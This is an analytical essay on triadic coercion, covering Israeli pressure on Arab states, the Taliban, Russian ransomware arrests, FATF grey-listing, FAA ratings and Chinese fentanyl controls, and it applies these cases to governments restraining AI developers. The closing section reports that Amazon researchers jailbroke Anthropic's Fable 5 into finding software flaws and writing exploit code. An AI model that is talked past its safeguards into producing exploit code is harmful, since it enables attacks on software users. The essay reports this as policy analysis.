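Egypt is Pearlman and Atzili's clearest example of success. After 1949, Palestinians crossed into Israel from Egyptian-held territory, and some of them attacked soldiers or civilians. Israel retaliated against Egyptian state targets. According to Pearlman and Atzili, both King Farouk and the officers who overthrew him in 1952 wanted to stop the crossings but lacked the policing power and authority to do so in the Gaza Strip. After a deadly Israeli raid on Gaza in February 1955, Gamal Abdel Nasser's government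 began sponsoring attacks itself.

Israel, Britain and France invaded Egypt in 1956. Nasser's army did badly, but American and Soviet pressure made the invaders withdraw, and he became much stronger at home. He had learned that he couldn't win a war against Israel. Egypt then took control of its side of the border, especially along the Gaza Strip, and prevented attacks from its territory.

The Egyptian case supports the theory, but the 1956 war changed several things at once. Pearlman and Atzili themselves say the war gave Nasser both more power to restrain the groups and a stronger motive to do so. UN peacekeepers also patrolled the border from 1957 until 1967, and nobody knows how quiet the border would have been without them.

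The Baath Party took power in Syria in 1963 but soon split into factions. *Wendy Pearlman and Boaz Atzili's "Triadic Coercion"* (Pearlman 2019) describes how rival leaders gave Palestinian guerrillas unprecedented support and freedom. Israel struck Syria hard and demanded that it secure the border, but the regime was too divided to do so. According to Atzili, in *Israel's Next War with Hezbollah*, Israeli threats worked in the 1970s, when Hafez al-Assad firmly controlled the country. UN troops also arrived on that border in 1974.

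The 2006 Lebanon war shows in more detail how the strategy fails. In July, Hezbollah, an armed movement with seats in the Lebanese cabinet, captured two Israeli soldiers. Israel's military wanted to respond mainly by targeting the Lebanese state. The United States objected because it supported Lebanon's prime minister, and the Israeli government rejected the plan as official policy. Atzili says the military carried out much of the plan anyway.

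On 9 August, Israel's chief of staff, Dan Halutz, told ministers that Israel could cut Lebanon's electricity and fuel in steps until the country took responsibility for Hezbollah. One minister asked whether the Lebanese government could stop Hezbollah even if it wanted to. Halutz reportedly replied that this was "not my business". Earlier, the speaker of Lebanon's parliament had reportedly offered to keep his own movement, a rival of Hezbollah, out of the war if Israel didn't attack it, but Israel attacked the movement on 14 July.

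The Lebanese army moved into the south after the war, but it didn't disarm Hezbollah. The war killed 165 Israelis. Hezbollah had killed about four a year over the previous six years, so at that rate it would have taken about forty years to kill as many. Pearlman and Atzili acknowledge that the old rate might not have lasted, but they found no sign that Israeli leaders had made this comparison.

One can make a better case for the war than they do. The border stayed mostly quiet until October 2023, and Hezbollah's leader, Hassan Nasrallah, said soon after the war that he wouldn't have ordered the capture if he had known what would follow. But if the war deterred Hezbollah, it did so by hurting the group and its supporters directly, since the Lebanese government never gained control over it.

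Pearlman and Atzili think states keep punishing weak hosts because of their strategic culture, the beliefs and habits of the people who make security policy. Israeli leaders felt that Lebanon ought to control its border, and this mattered more to them than whether it could. A government whose networks a foreign AI model had just damaged might likewise feel that the developer's home state should have prevented the incident, even if that state's regulators could not have done so.

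### Hosts that don't want to comply

A strong host can still refuse to act against a group. Fraiman's *Not in your backyard*, a 2014 doctoral thesis at MIT, calls the same strategy transitive compellence and explains its results by how much compliance would harm the host. The host may lose the benefit of attacks that weaken its enemy, and acting against the group may start a long political or military conflict at home. Foreign and domestic interests can also conflict, for example when a group embarrasses its host abroad but is popular with the host's citizens.

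An example with invented numbers illustrates how this fits with the argument about strength. Suppose a foreign penalty would cost the host $1bn and has an 80% chance of following if the host does nothing. A strong host can cut that chance to 20% by fighting the group, which saves it $600m on average. A weak host can cut it only to 70%, which saves $100m. If the fight costs $300m, only the strong host should act. But if the group is also worth $400m to the strong host as an ally, acting costs $700m in total, so the strong host won't act either.

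The coercing state could overcome this by making a bigger threat. The strong host would comply if the penalty exceeded about $1.2bn, whereas the weak one would comply only if it exceeded $3bn. Imposing such a penalty on a weak host might also destroy what little capacity it had.

One of Fraiman's cases is Turkey's pressure on Syria over the PKK, a Kurdish armed group. Syria had sheltered the PKK's leader, Abdullah Öcalan, for years, and supporting the group gave it some leverage in disputes with Turkey. In October 1998 Turkey massed troops on the border and threatened to attack. Syria made Öcalan leave within days and signed an agreement to stop supporting the PKK. The case fits both theories because Syria's president, Hafez al-Assad, was strong enough to act against the PKK and didn't value it enough to fight a war over it.

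Jordan, another of Fraiman's cases, shows how much harm a host state can suffer when it acts against armed groups. Israel raided Jordan repeatedly in the late 1960s because Palestinian groups based there were attacking it. King Hussein sent his army against the groups in full force only in September 1970, after they had hijacked airliners and openly challenged his rule. The fighting killed thousands of people. Israeli pressure had made hosting the groups more harmful to Jordan, but Hussein was also acting to keep his throne.

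The two theories disagree less than they first appear to, because Pearlman and Atzili say that a minimum of strength is necessary for success, which leaves room for strong hosts that refuse. South Asian Voices' *SAV Review Analyzing Triadic Coercion in South Asia* reads them as making the stronger claim that strength is the overriding factor, whether or not the host is inclined to cooperate. The review supports this with a case from the 1980s, when Pakistan's intelligence service gave some help to Sikh separatists in India. India retaliated with covert attacks inside Pakistan, which was then under the firm control of General Zia-ul-Haq, and the two countries' intelligence chiefs agreed to stop.

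That case offers little evidence about whether a state can control an independent group, because Zia only had to end his own agency's support. The later Pakistani cases are also hard to interpret. Pearlman and Atzili attribute India's failure to get Pakistan to act in 2001 and 2008 to the weakness of Pakistan's regime, partly because intelligence agencies kept helping militants whom the state had banned. But a government can ban a group in public and willingly let its spies keep funding it. If researchers count every such case as weakness, hardly any evidence could show that a strong host had refused.

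### Other ways to work through a third party

Sobelman (2023), in *Re-conceptualizing triangular coercion in International Relations*, describes a broader strategy in which a state with little leverage over its target threatens a third party that the target depends on. This works only if the third party has leverage over the target and is vulnerable to the coercing state. Lebanon in the 1990s was vulnerable to Israel but had too little leverage over Hezbollah, so Israel's pressure failed.

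Sobelman's successes involve governments pressing their own partners. In 1938 Nazi Germany got Britain and France to force Czechoslovakia to give up territory. In October 1973 the Soviet Union threatened to intervene after Israeli troops surrounded an Egyptian army. The United States put its forces on alert but also pressed Israel to stop and let supplies through to the trapped Egyptians. Israel depended heavily on American weapons, so Washington could restrain a partner it valued. A government restraining a leading AI company is more like Washington restraining Israel than like an army fighting guerrillas, although Washington asked Israel for one visible concession rather than years of careful engineering.

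The coercing state can also try to make a weak host stronger. India wanted Bhutan to expel militants who were using its forests as a base for attacks in north-east India. India warned that their presence threatened relations between the two countries, but it also trained Bhutan's army and did not attack the camps itself. In December 2003 Bhutan launched its first military operation in 140 years and drove the militants out. By then the militants had also become a threat to Bhutan's own stability, according to South Asian Voices, so the government had its own reasons to act.

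Mezzell (2019), in *Deterring Terrorists Abroad*, is much more pessimistic about such help. She studies "indirect deterrence", which is American military aid meant to help fragile states keep terrorists out. This aid doesn't involve punishing hosts, so her findings don't contradict Pearlman and Atzili's. She cites statistical studies linking American military aid to more civil wars in the recipient countries during the Cold War and more repression afterwards, though the United States may also send more aid where trouble is already likely.

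Mezzell's main example is Yemen, which received more than $500m between 2007 and 2012 to fight al-Qaeda's local branch. President Ali Abdullah Saleh took much of the money for himself, and the group's growth kept the money coming. His successor worried more about the Houthi rebels, who seized the capital in 2014. Mezzell accepts that one case isn't conclusive. But a host that wants to act, as Bhutan did, can use help in a way that a host with other priorities won't. The same would probably be true if foreign experts offered to help a government supervise its AI developers.

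### The Taliban and al-Qaeda

On 7 August 1998 al-Qaeda bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania, killing 224 people. Its leader, Osama bin Laden, was living in Afghanistan under the protection of the Taliban, who ruled most of the country. Two weeks later the United States fired cruise missiles at al-Qaeda's camps in Afghanistan. American diplomats demanded that the Taliban hand bin Laden over, and warned that the United States would hold the Taliban responsible for further attacks.

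The United States banned most trade with the Taliban in July 1999. That October the UN Security Council ordered them to surrender bin Laden, and when they didn't, it grounded their international flights and froze their funds. In December 2000, two months after al-Qaeda killed 17 sailors on the destroyer USS *Cole*, the Council added an arms embargo. The Taliban offered alternatives, such as a trial before Afghan judges or a panel of Islamic scholars, but they never handed him over.

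The Taliban could enforce a very unpopular policy when they chose to, although their institutions were crude enough that one could count them as a weak host. In July 2000 they banned opium poppies, the main source of income for many farmers, and by the following year cultivation in Afghanistan had fallen by about 90%. They could probably also have arrested a man with his own armed followers, though it would have been dangerous.

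Complying would have hurt the Taliban, though. Al-Qaeda gave them money and fighters for their civil war, and its men murdered the Taliban's most important opponent, Ahmad Shah Massoud, on 9 September 2001. Giving up a Muslim guest to Americans would also have damaged the authority of the Taliban's leader, Mullah Omar, among his own followers. The sanctions did him little harm in comparison, because only three countries recognised his government and it had few flights or foreign bank accounts to lose.

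The missile strikes may even have made Omar less willing to give up bin Laden. Prince Turki al-Faisal, then head of Saudi intelligence, has said that Omar agreed to do so in June 1998 but angrily refused when they met again in September, after the strikes. Nobody has confirmed that Omar's original promise was sincere.

After al-Qaeda killed nearly 3,000 people in the United States on 11 September 2001, President George W. Bush told the Taliban to surrender al-Qaeda's leaders or share their fate. A council of Afghan clerics recommended asking Osama bin Laden to leave voluntarily, but the Taliban's leader, Mullah Omar, still wouldn't hand him over. American bombing began on 7 October, and the Taliban lost Kabul within six weeks. The threat may have failed because Omar doubted that the Americans would carry it out, or that they would leave him in power if he complied.

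### Russia and the ransomware gangs

Ransomware is software that locks a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment for releasing them. Many ransomware gangs operate from Russia, whose powerful security service can reach them. In May 2021 one gang's attack shut down Colonial Pipeline, which carries about half the fuel used on the American East Coast. The company paid a ransom of roughly $4.4m. In Geneva the next month, President Joe Biden warned Vladimir Putin of consequences if such attacks continued, and the two leaders set up a group of officials to discuss the problem.

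In July an attack linked to another gang, REvil, hit victims in at least 17 countries. Biden telephoned Putin and afterwards told journalists that he expected Russia to act against ransomware operations on its soil, even if the state hadn't sponsored them, if the United States gave it enough information about who was responsible (Miller and Tucker, 2021, *Biden tells Putin Russia must crack down on cybercriminals*). The Kremlin replied that American agencies hadn't made any requests for a month. Biden's threat was vague. The White House's *Readout of President Joseph R. Biden, Jr. Call with President Vladimir Putin* (2021) mentions only "any necessary action".

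Crime forums and foreign investigators put pressure on the gangs before Moscow did. About a week after the Colonial attack, two large Russian-language crime forums banned ransomware advertisements, apparently to avoid attention. Later that year, investigators from several countries hacked into REvil's systems and forced it offline, and in November European police announced the arrest of seven of its affiliates.

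On 14 January 2022 Russia's security service, the FSB, announced that it had detained 14 alleged members of REvil after an American request. KrebsOnSecurity (2022) reported that FSB officers had searched more than two dozen addresses and seized 20 expensive cars and cash worth several million dollars. The raids showed that Russia was able to do what Biden had asked, but they came six months after his request, when REvil was no longer operating.

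An American official credited the arrests to Biden's diplomacy and to information that Washington had shared, according to the White House's *Background Press Call by a Senior Administration Official on Cybersecurity* (2022). The official said that one of the men had carried out the Colonial attack, and saw no connection with the crisis over Ukraine, on whose border Russia had massed about 100,000 troops. Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security firm CrowdStrike, called the arrests "ransomware diplomacy" and thought Moscow was offering further cooperation if Washington held back from severe sanctions over an invasion. Analysts at the security company Recorded Future suspected that the Kremlin wanted the arrests to help it deny working with criminals, according to Industrial Cyber's *Recorded Future releases cyber threat analysis covering cybercrime*.

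These explanations are partly compatible. The FSB may have used American information to identify whom to arrest, while the Ukraine crisis gave the Kremlin a reason to do it that month. Later events fit Alperovitch's reading best. Russia invaded Ukraine in February and came under heavy sanctions, after which it had little to gain from further arrests. In April a Russian official told the newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta that Washington had closed the channel, according to TASS's *US unilaterally shuts down communication channel with Russia on cybersecurity*. CyberScoop's *REvil prosecutions reach a dead end, Russian media reports* reported that an American spokesperson said only that the group hadn't met since the invasion.

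The criminal cases also shrank. Russian prosecutors decided not to charge the men with attacks on Americans and blamed a lack of American cooperation, as SC Media's *Russia nixes US charges against REvil defendants as cooperation fizzles* reported. Only eight of the 14 went to court. Four received sentences of up to six and a half years in October 2024. The other four received five years in June 2025 for crimes involving stolen payment cards, but were released because of the time they had already spent in custody, according to The Record's *Russia releases REvil members after convictions for payment card fraud* (2025).

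More than three years in custody is a real penalty and might have frightened other gangs, but they evidently didn't expect the arrests to continue. Ransom payments worldwide fell in 2022, but the blockchain analysis company Chainalysis put them at more than $1bn in 2023, a record at the time. Some of that money went to gangs outside Russia, so the figure is only a rough guide to what Russian criminals were doing.

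Russia's own rules, by contrast, seem to have influenced the gangs a great deal. Experts told the US-funded broadcaster RFE/RL that the Kremlin had long ignored hackers who left Russian companies and citizens alone. Several gangs, including REvil, wrote their software so that it wouldn't run on computers set to Russian. The Russian state could thus get private criminals to respect a limit without inspectors or licences, as long as the state itself cared about that limit.

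Russia has arrested more cybercriminals since an international police campaign began in May 2024. Recorded Future's *Dark Covenant 3.0* (2025) calls the result "controlled impunity", in which Moscow gives up expendable criminals and protects those useful to the state. Alperovitch noticed something similar in earlier police cooperation, which dated back to a 1994 agreement. He told Zero Day, in *When Russia Helped the U.S. Nab Cybercriminals*, that Russia gradually lost interest in helping, and that the United States had also begun asking about hackers who worked with Russian intelligence.

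American prosecutors have had more success when they didn't need Russia's cooperation, though such arrests are possible only when suspects travel abroad. Police in Rome arrested Aleksei Volkov, a Russian who had helped ransomware gangs attack dozens of American targets, and Italy extradited him. An American court sentenced him to 81 months in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Russian Citizen Sentenced to Prison for Hacking U.S. Companies*.

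### AI developers compared with militants and hackers

By Pearlman and Atzili's standard, China is clearly a strong host. The United States has the capacity, but its president, Congress, courts and states can block one another, so it may be less cohesive. In Syria after 1963, rival leaders competed for the guerrillas' support and found it hard to agree on restraining them. American politicians who competed for AI companies' support might have the same difficulty.

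A government could restrain an AI developer without an army, because the developer has a registered office and known managers, and its staff won't resist by force. Al-Qaeda wanted to carry out attacks, whereas a developer normally doesn't want its model to break into a foreign ministry, so the government would only be asking it to take more care to prevent something it already wants to avoid. However, outsiders would find it much harder to check whether a developer had complied. Israel could count raids across its border, and Washington could see whether bin Laden was in custody, but greater care inside a company is difficult to observe.

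The main difficulty is that governments value AI developers, which are lawful businesses that bring them investment, tax revenue and military technology. In Fraiman's terms, restraining them is costly both at home and in competition with other states. Russia's conduct suggests that a capable government might make an example of a small company it didn't need, share some information, and leave its leading developers alone. The threatening state might accept that as compliance, as Washington at first did with the REvil arrests.

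Selection effects limit what these cases can show. Most begin after a group has attacked, so they leave out hosts that restrained a group after a private warning. That omission would make triadic coercion look less effective than it is. Coercing states also choose which hosts to threaten. The book's cases come mainly from one region and one coercing state, and the political scientist Shibley Telhami notes in his endorsement of the book that Israel uses the strategy far more than Turkey or India does.

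Which states were pressured matters most for AI. Egypt, Syria and Bhutan all restrained groups under pressure. Their governments were strong at home, but their armies couldn't have beaten the state threatening them. Nasser acted partly because he knew he would lose a war. The United States and China also have governments that are strong at home, but they could retaliate with nuclear weapons and large economies. Russia was the only host in these cases with a comparable arsenal, and it acted against a gang that had already stopped operating.

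## Do governments tighten control of lawful businesses under foreign pressure?

Banks, airlines and chemical suppliers are mostly lawful businesses that their governments want to prosper, so they resemble AI developers more than guerrillas or ransomware gangs do. Foreign pressure over such companies has often led governments to pass new laws, but it is harder to tell whether the companies changed their behavior.

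### Banks and the grey list

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is a group of 39 members, mostly governments, that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. The G7 countries set it up in 1989, when their main worry was drug money. Its standards aren't legally binding, but most non-member countries have promised through regional bodies to follow them. Assessors grade each country's laws and how well they work. A country with enough failing grades becomes eligible for public listing, but first gets some time to improve.

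Most listed countries are on what outsiders call the grey list. According to FATF's *grey list* (2026), these countries have committed to fixing their weaknesses within agreed timeframes. The New Zealand Department of Internal Affairs' *Jurisdictions under increased monitoring* (2026) reports that FATF added Iraq and Bosnia and Herzegovina in June 2026 and removed Algeria and Namibia. FATF has also called for countermeasures, but only against Iran and North Korea.

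Julia Morse, a political scientist and former FBI analyst, explained in a talk at the UCLA Burkle Center how the grey list hurts countries even though it doesn't require banks to do anything. Banks must already check who their customers are and look harder at risky ones, and regulators fine banks that don't. Standard Chartered was fined $1.1bn for money-laundering and sanctions breaches. The rules don't define a risky customer, so the list gives banks a simple way to decide. They delay payments involving listed countries, charge more for them, or stop doing business there. Morse calls this "unofficial market enforcement".

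Local banks, which seldom campaign for stricter regulation of themselves, then ask their government to get the country off the list. In the Philippines, the companies that handle money sent home by workers abroad were important advocates of reform. Governments also use the threat of economic harm to weaken opposition to new laws, according to *Economic impact of FATF Greylisting* (2024). Foreign pressure thus costs the regulated companies money before their own government acts, which gives them a reason to want supervision.

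In 2001 fewer than ten countries had criminalized terrorist financing. Only about 20 had a strong law against it in 2009, but more than 100 did by 2015. In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, Morse (2019) attributes much of this change to the present FATF list, which began in February 2010. By her figures, almost every listed country had adopted a strong law within five years, compared with about a quarter of the others. She estimates that listed countries were eight times as likely to adopt one.

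This evidence is observational. FATF listed the countries with the biggest gaps in their laws and generally kept them on the list until they closed those gaps, so the result partly follows from the rules for removal. But those countries would also be expected to reform slowly. In 2009 none of them had a strong law, compared with about 20% of the countries that FATF never listed. Germany and Brazil, which were not listed, took longer to reform than some countries that were. Morse also found that listed countries acted fastest where cross-border banking was important, as her explanation predicts.

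The size of the financial penalty is less certain. Morse estimated that listing reduced cross-border bank lending by about 14%, but gaps in the data meant that estimate covered only ten listed countries. With all 47 listed countries included, the estimated fall is under 3% and could be due to chance. In *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, Lagarda and Verastegui (2026) used different methods and more frequent data, and found that grey-listing cut banking and capital inflows by 1.3–2.6% of quarterly GDP. The effect was mainly in emerging and developing economies and in countries that trade a lot.

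A government may also pass a law because it believes listing would be ruinous, even if the actual harm would be modest. This belief is enough for deterrence, at least until someone tests it.

Lagarda and Verastegui also found that countries recover only 40–70% of the lost inflows after leaving the list, probably because banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have cut. This incomplete recovery makes the threat of listing stronger, but it gives a country already on the list less to gain from reform. FATF can't fix this alone, since it doesn't control the banks. A threatening state that relied on investors or cloud-computing companies to punish a home state might also have trouble getting them to resume business once the home state complied.

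New laws haven't reliably changed how banks behave. Nershi (2024), in *Estimating Money Laundering's Costs*, notes that 96% of states comply or largely comply with the directive to make money laundering a crime. Yet leaked files showed HSBC's Swiss bankers helping clients hide €180.6bn from tax authorities, and the Panama Papers, a leak from a law firm, exposed banks and lawyers doing business with corrupt officials and organised crime. The HSBC accounts predate FATF's present list, so they are weak evidence against it. Stronger evidence comes from field experiments, in which banks often failed to screen customers as the law required. Banks in wealthy countries, which FATF rarely lists, were among the worst.

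Terrorist attacks become less frequent and less deadly after countries adopt strong laws against terrorist financing. Morse doesn't claim that the laws caused this, because a government worried enough to pass one is probably taking other measures too. Laws against money laundering are harder to assess because there is no good count of the crime. FATF now grades both whether a country has the laws and whether its system works, but assessors disagree about what an effective system looks like.

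### One country's airlines and a safety rating

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has assessed foreign aviation authorities since 1992. The FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2024) explains that it rates a country's ability to supervise its airlines, not the airlines themselves. The eight criteria include the country's aviation law, the training of its inspectors, and whether the authority gets safety problems fixed. They come from the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, so the FAA is applying standards that other governments have already accepted. *IASA Program* also reports that two-thirds of the authorities examined in the first assessments fell short.

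Countries that meet the standards are in Category 1, and the rest are in Category 2. Airlines from a Category 2 country can keep their existing flights to the United States but can't add any, and American airlines can't sell seats on those flights under their own names. These restrictions apply regardless of an airline's own record, just as the EU's fishing cards affect even careful boat owners.

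FAA assessors examined Mexico's aviation authority between October 2020 and February 2021. On 20 May, Mexico published changes to its aviation law in response to the audit, according to JD Supra's *Mexico Updates Civil Aviation Law*. Five days later, the FAA still downgraded Mexico to Category 2 and offered to help it regain its earlier rating (*Federal Aviation Administration Announces Results of Mexico's Safety Assessment*, 2021).

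Mexican airlines carried 26.5% of passengers between Mexico and the United States in May 2021. Their share then fell to about 21%, according to Mexico Now's *Mexican airlines recover market share against U.S. airlines*. By June 2023 the downgrade had cost them more than $1bn, by an industry estimate in Aviacionline's *Mexico's airlines lost over one billion dollars due to safety downgrade* (2023). The airlines' national chamber, as Mexico News Daily reported, and the international airline association IATA (2023) both urged the government to concentrate on regaining Category 1. American airlines could keep adding routes in the meantime, so the FAA's decision helped its own country's industry, which gives a downgraded country some reason to suspect the motive.

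Mexico had 39 deficiencies to correct. In December 2022 the transport minister told legislators that the aviation authority had dealt with almost 80% of them (Milenio, 2022). In April 2023 the lower house voted 470 to 0 for further legal changes, which the Cámara de Diputados (2023) announced as a reform to recover Category 1. The law, published as the *Decreto por el que se reforman, adicionan y derogan diversas disposiciones* (Diario Oficial de la Federación, 2023), gave the authority technical, operational and administrative autonomy, along with the power to inspect and certify airports, close unsafe ones and impose penalties.

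The FAA restored Mexico's top safety rating on 14 September 2023, nearly 28 months after downgrading it (*Federal Aviation Administration Returns Mexico to Highest Aviation Safety Status*, 2023). American experts had visited several times to help. Mexico's government expected more than 50 new routes (Mexico News Daily, *Over 50 new flights expected between Mexico and the US*). By November, Mexican airlines' market share was slightly above its level before the downgrade. Unlike the listed countries in Lagarda and Verastegui's data, Mexico seems to have recovered its losses soon after complying.

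The foreign penalty clearly changed the regulator, but there is less evidence that it made Mexican flights safer. The FAA already oversees foreign airlines on their American routes, so the largest Mexican airlines had a separate reason to be careful. The FAA never published Mexico's specific failings, according to Travel Weekly's *FAA restores top safety rating for Mexico's civil aviation*, so outsiders can't easily check what improved. In November 2024 Mexico Business News reported a warning that budget cuts threatened the regulator's ability to maintain safety standards. Mexico still had the top rating, Category 1, the following April, according to the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2025).

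A freeze on new business might suit AI better than an outright ban. Importing countries could let a foreign developer keep selling the models already on their markets but block new ones until the home state's regulator met an agreed standard. Customers would lose nothing at first, so the threat would be easier to carry out. The freeze would still hurt the developer within months, because AI models go out of date much faster than air routes do.

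### China and the ingredients of fentanyl

American pressure on China over fentanyl is the closest case to one great power threatening another over private companies. Fentanyl is a synthetic opioid about 50 times as strong as heroin. Until 2019, Chinese sellers were the main source of the illicit fentanyl that reached the United States, much of it by post. China had banned 25 versions of the drug one at a time, but chemists could get around each ban by altering the molecule slightly.

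In December 2018 Xi Jinping promised Donald Trump that China would ban the whole class of fentanyl-type drugs, including versions nobody had made yet. The ban took effect on 1 May 2019. American officials later said that shipments of finished fentanyl directly from China had fallen almost to zero. The Chinese state was strong enough to control its sellers, as research on triadic coercion would predict, and many of them stopped selling the banned product once the law changed.

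Chinese companies and brokers instead supplied fentanyl's ingredients to Mexican criminal groups, who made the drug and smuggled it into the United States. American deaths from synthetic opioids, mostly fentanyl, rose from about 36,000 in 2019 to about 74,000 in 2022. Many of the ingredients have lawful uses, and exporting one that China hadn't yet controlled generally didn't break Chinese law. In 2024 Reuters reported that its journalists had spent about $3,600, mostly with sellers in China, on enough chemicals and equipment to make at least three million fentanyl tablets, though they didn't make any.

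Beijing also learned that it could use its cooperation to bargain. It suspended joint work on drugs in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. It resumed the work in November 2023, when Xi met President Joe Biden in California and the US lifted trade restrictions on a Chinese police laboratory. China then warned its chemical companies about exports to North America, and in September 2024 it controlled three more drug ingredients. A UN commission had voted in March 2022 to control all three, so traffickers had had more than two years to look for substitutes.

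The United States also pursued the companies directly. Police in Fiji detained two managers of a Chinese chemical supplier, Amarvel Biotech, in 2023 and sent them to the United States, where a jury convicted them in January 2025. As with the Russian hackers, this approach works only when the people targeted travel abroad.

Trump imposed a 10% tariff on Chinese goods over fentanyl in February 2025 and doubled it in March. China responded with its own tariffs, including 10–15% on American farm products. But in July it also placed controls on two more fentanyl ingredients and on nitazenes, another class of synthetic opioids that traffickers had begun to sell. Trump and Xi made a deal in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. On 10 November the United States cut the fentanyl tariff back to 10%, and China suspended its retaliation and began to require licences for exports of 13 chemicals to the United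 States, Canada and Mexico. Companies could still export the chemicals to most other countries without a licence, and buyers there could forward them to North America.

The tariff was a very indirect way to put pressure on chemical sellers. A 20% tariff on the roughly $440bn of goods that the United States imported from China in 2024 would have come to about $88bn a year, but trade shrank and importers paid much of the tariff. Makers of toys and furniture bore most of the Chinese share of the cost. A chemical seller that shipped ingredients to Mexico didn't pay the tariff, so it faced no pressure from it unless Beijing acted.

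In February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency-powers law behind the fentanyl tariff didn't authorise tariffs. The tariff ended, although China had done nothing new to earn its removal. The ruling didn't affect China's licensing rules, but it left the US without its quickest way to restore the penalty if China stopped enforcing them. Trump soon used a different law to put a temporary tariff on imports from nearly every country. That tariff applied to China however well it policed its chemical companies, so it gave China no further reason to police them.

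### How far did the supply of fentanyl fall?

The supply of fentanyl seems to have fallen. The average purity of the fentanyl powder that the US Drug Enforcement Administration tested dropped from just under 20% in 2023 to about 11% in 2024. American border officers seized roughly 27,000 pounds of fentanyl in the 2023 fiscal year and less than half as much two years later, though seizures also depend on how hard officers look. Deaths from synthetic opioids fell by about a third in 2024, to around 48,000.

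The tariffs can't explain a fall in deaths that happened before Trump imposed them. Chinese enforcement after November 2023 might explain part of it. Drug-policy researchers including Peter Reuter and Jonathan Caulkins argued in *Science* in January 2026 that the fentanyl trade had suffered a supply shock, possibly because of Chinese action against ingredients. Deaths also fell in Canada, where Canadian groups make much of the fentanyl from Chinese chemicals, so trouble inside the Mexican cartels wouldn't easily explain the decline there.

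But American overdose deaths began to fall in mid-2023, some months before China resumed its cooperation. Naloxone, a drug that reverses overdoses, had become much easier to get, and many of the people most at risk had already died. One faction of Mexico's Sinaloa cartel had also announced a ban on fentanyl, and the cartel later split in a violent feud. Nobody can say with confidence how much of the decline Beijing caused.

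Suppliers were still adapting in 2025. In January, American prosecutors charged two Indian companies with supplying ingredients, which suggests that some of the trade could move abroad, just as shipowners had moved to new flags. AI developers might also switch products, as the chemical sellers did, if a red line covered particular models or training methods but not close substitutes. A red line would be harder to get round if it covered a whole class of dangerous behaviour, as the 2019 ban covered a whole class of substances.

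### Four features of the penalties

The bank and airline penalties share several features that the fentanyl tariff had only in part.

| | Banks | Airlines | Fentanyl ingredients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Graded penalty | Time to improve, then the grey list, then countermeasures | No new routes; old ones continue | Tariff of 10%, then 20%, then 10% |
| Published test for removal | Yes, an action plan for each country | General criteria, but not Mexico's own failings | None; the president decided |
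| Identifiable regulator | Usually a central bank or finance ministry | One aviation authority | Police and several ministries |
| Who loses money | Banks and their customers | Airlines | Mostly exporters of other goods |

The last row of the table probably matters most. Mexico's airlines and the banks in listed countries lost money until their governments improved supervision, so they lobbied for better supervision. Chinese toy makers could only ask Beijing to settle with Washington by whatever means it chose. A threatening state that wants AI developers to press for supervision should therefore target the AI trade, even if tariffs on other goods would hurt the home state more.

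An AI version would also need a test that a government could pass. Experts don't agree on how to make a frontier model safe, but the test could assess the regulator instead, as most of the aviation criteria do. Foreign assessors could check whether a home state had a licensing law, trained inspectors, access to developers' records and the power to stop a training run. But a government could pass such a test with good laws and poor screening, much as FATF's members pass theirs.

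A regulator is also easier to set up when it has few companies to watch. China has well over 100,000 chemical companies, by American estimates, and many of those selling ingredients are small brokers that can close and reopen under another name. A frontier AI developer can't do this because it relies on data centres.

Most of the governments that gave way to FATF and the FAA were much weaker than the countries behind the penalties. FATF has never put the United States on its list, although Morse points out that U.S. trust and property rules let foreigners hide money there, and that even a small criminal share of the world's largest financial system is a large sum. China changed its fentanyl laws, but it retaliated first, and the concession did little economic harm because the ingredients are worth almost nothing to its economy.

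## Are governments able to control their AI developers?

Thailand had officials who could inspect trawlers, Mexico had officials who could inspect airlines, and China had officials who could inspect chemical sellers, even if they hadn't been doing it well. Governments are still deciding who should inspect frontier AI developers and with what powers. To control a developer, a government has to see what it is doing, order it to act or stop, check that it obeyed, and penalise it if it didn't.

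A government that is good at one task can still fail to control its developers because it is bad at another. In the earlier example of a $50bn licence, the developer took extra care only if it saw at least a 30% chance of losing the licence after a crossing. If the government detected half of all crossings, it would have to revoke the licence in 60% of those cases to reach 30%.

### How Washington withdrew two models

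The clearest example of American power over a developer came in June 2026. On 9 June Anthropic released a new model in two versions. Fable 5, for the general public, had safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of partners for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way round Fable's safeguards. They got Fable to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

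At 5:21pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to stop giving foreign nationals access to two of its models, including Fable 5. The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company couldn't reliably tell its foreign users from its American ones, so it shut the models down for everybody. Willison (2026), a programmer whose script sent Fable a greeting about once a minute, lost access at 9:59pm, less than five hours after the letter arrived.

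Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited foreign military intelligence as the reason. He wrote that users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might exploit the models, according to a Reuters report published in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

The two sides disagreed about what had led to the letter. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or pull the model, and the company had refused. Lawrence's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) quotes a senior official who blamed the company's "recklessness". Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and that other public models could find them too. It later tested eight other models, some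 much weaker than Fable, and all eight could write the same exploit code.

A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable before its release and approved it. If so, officials had tested the model themselves but still learned of the jailbreak from Amazon. Amazon was unusually well placed to look for jailbreaks because it invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power.

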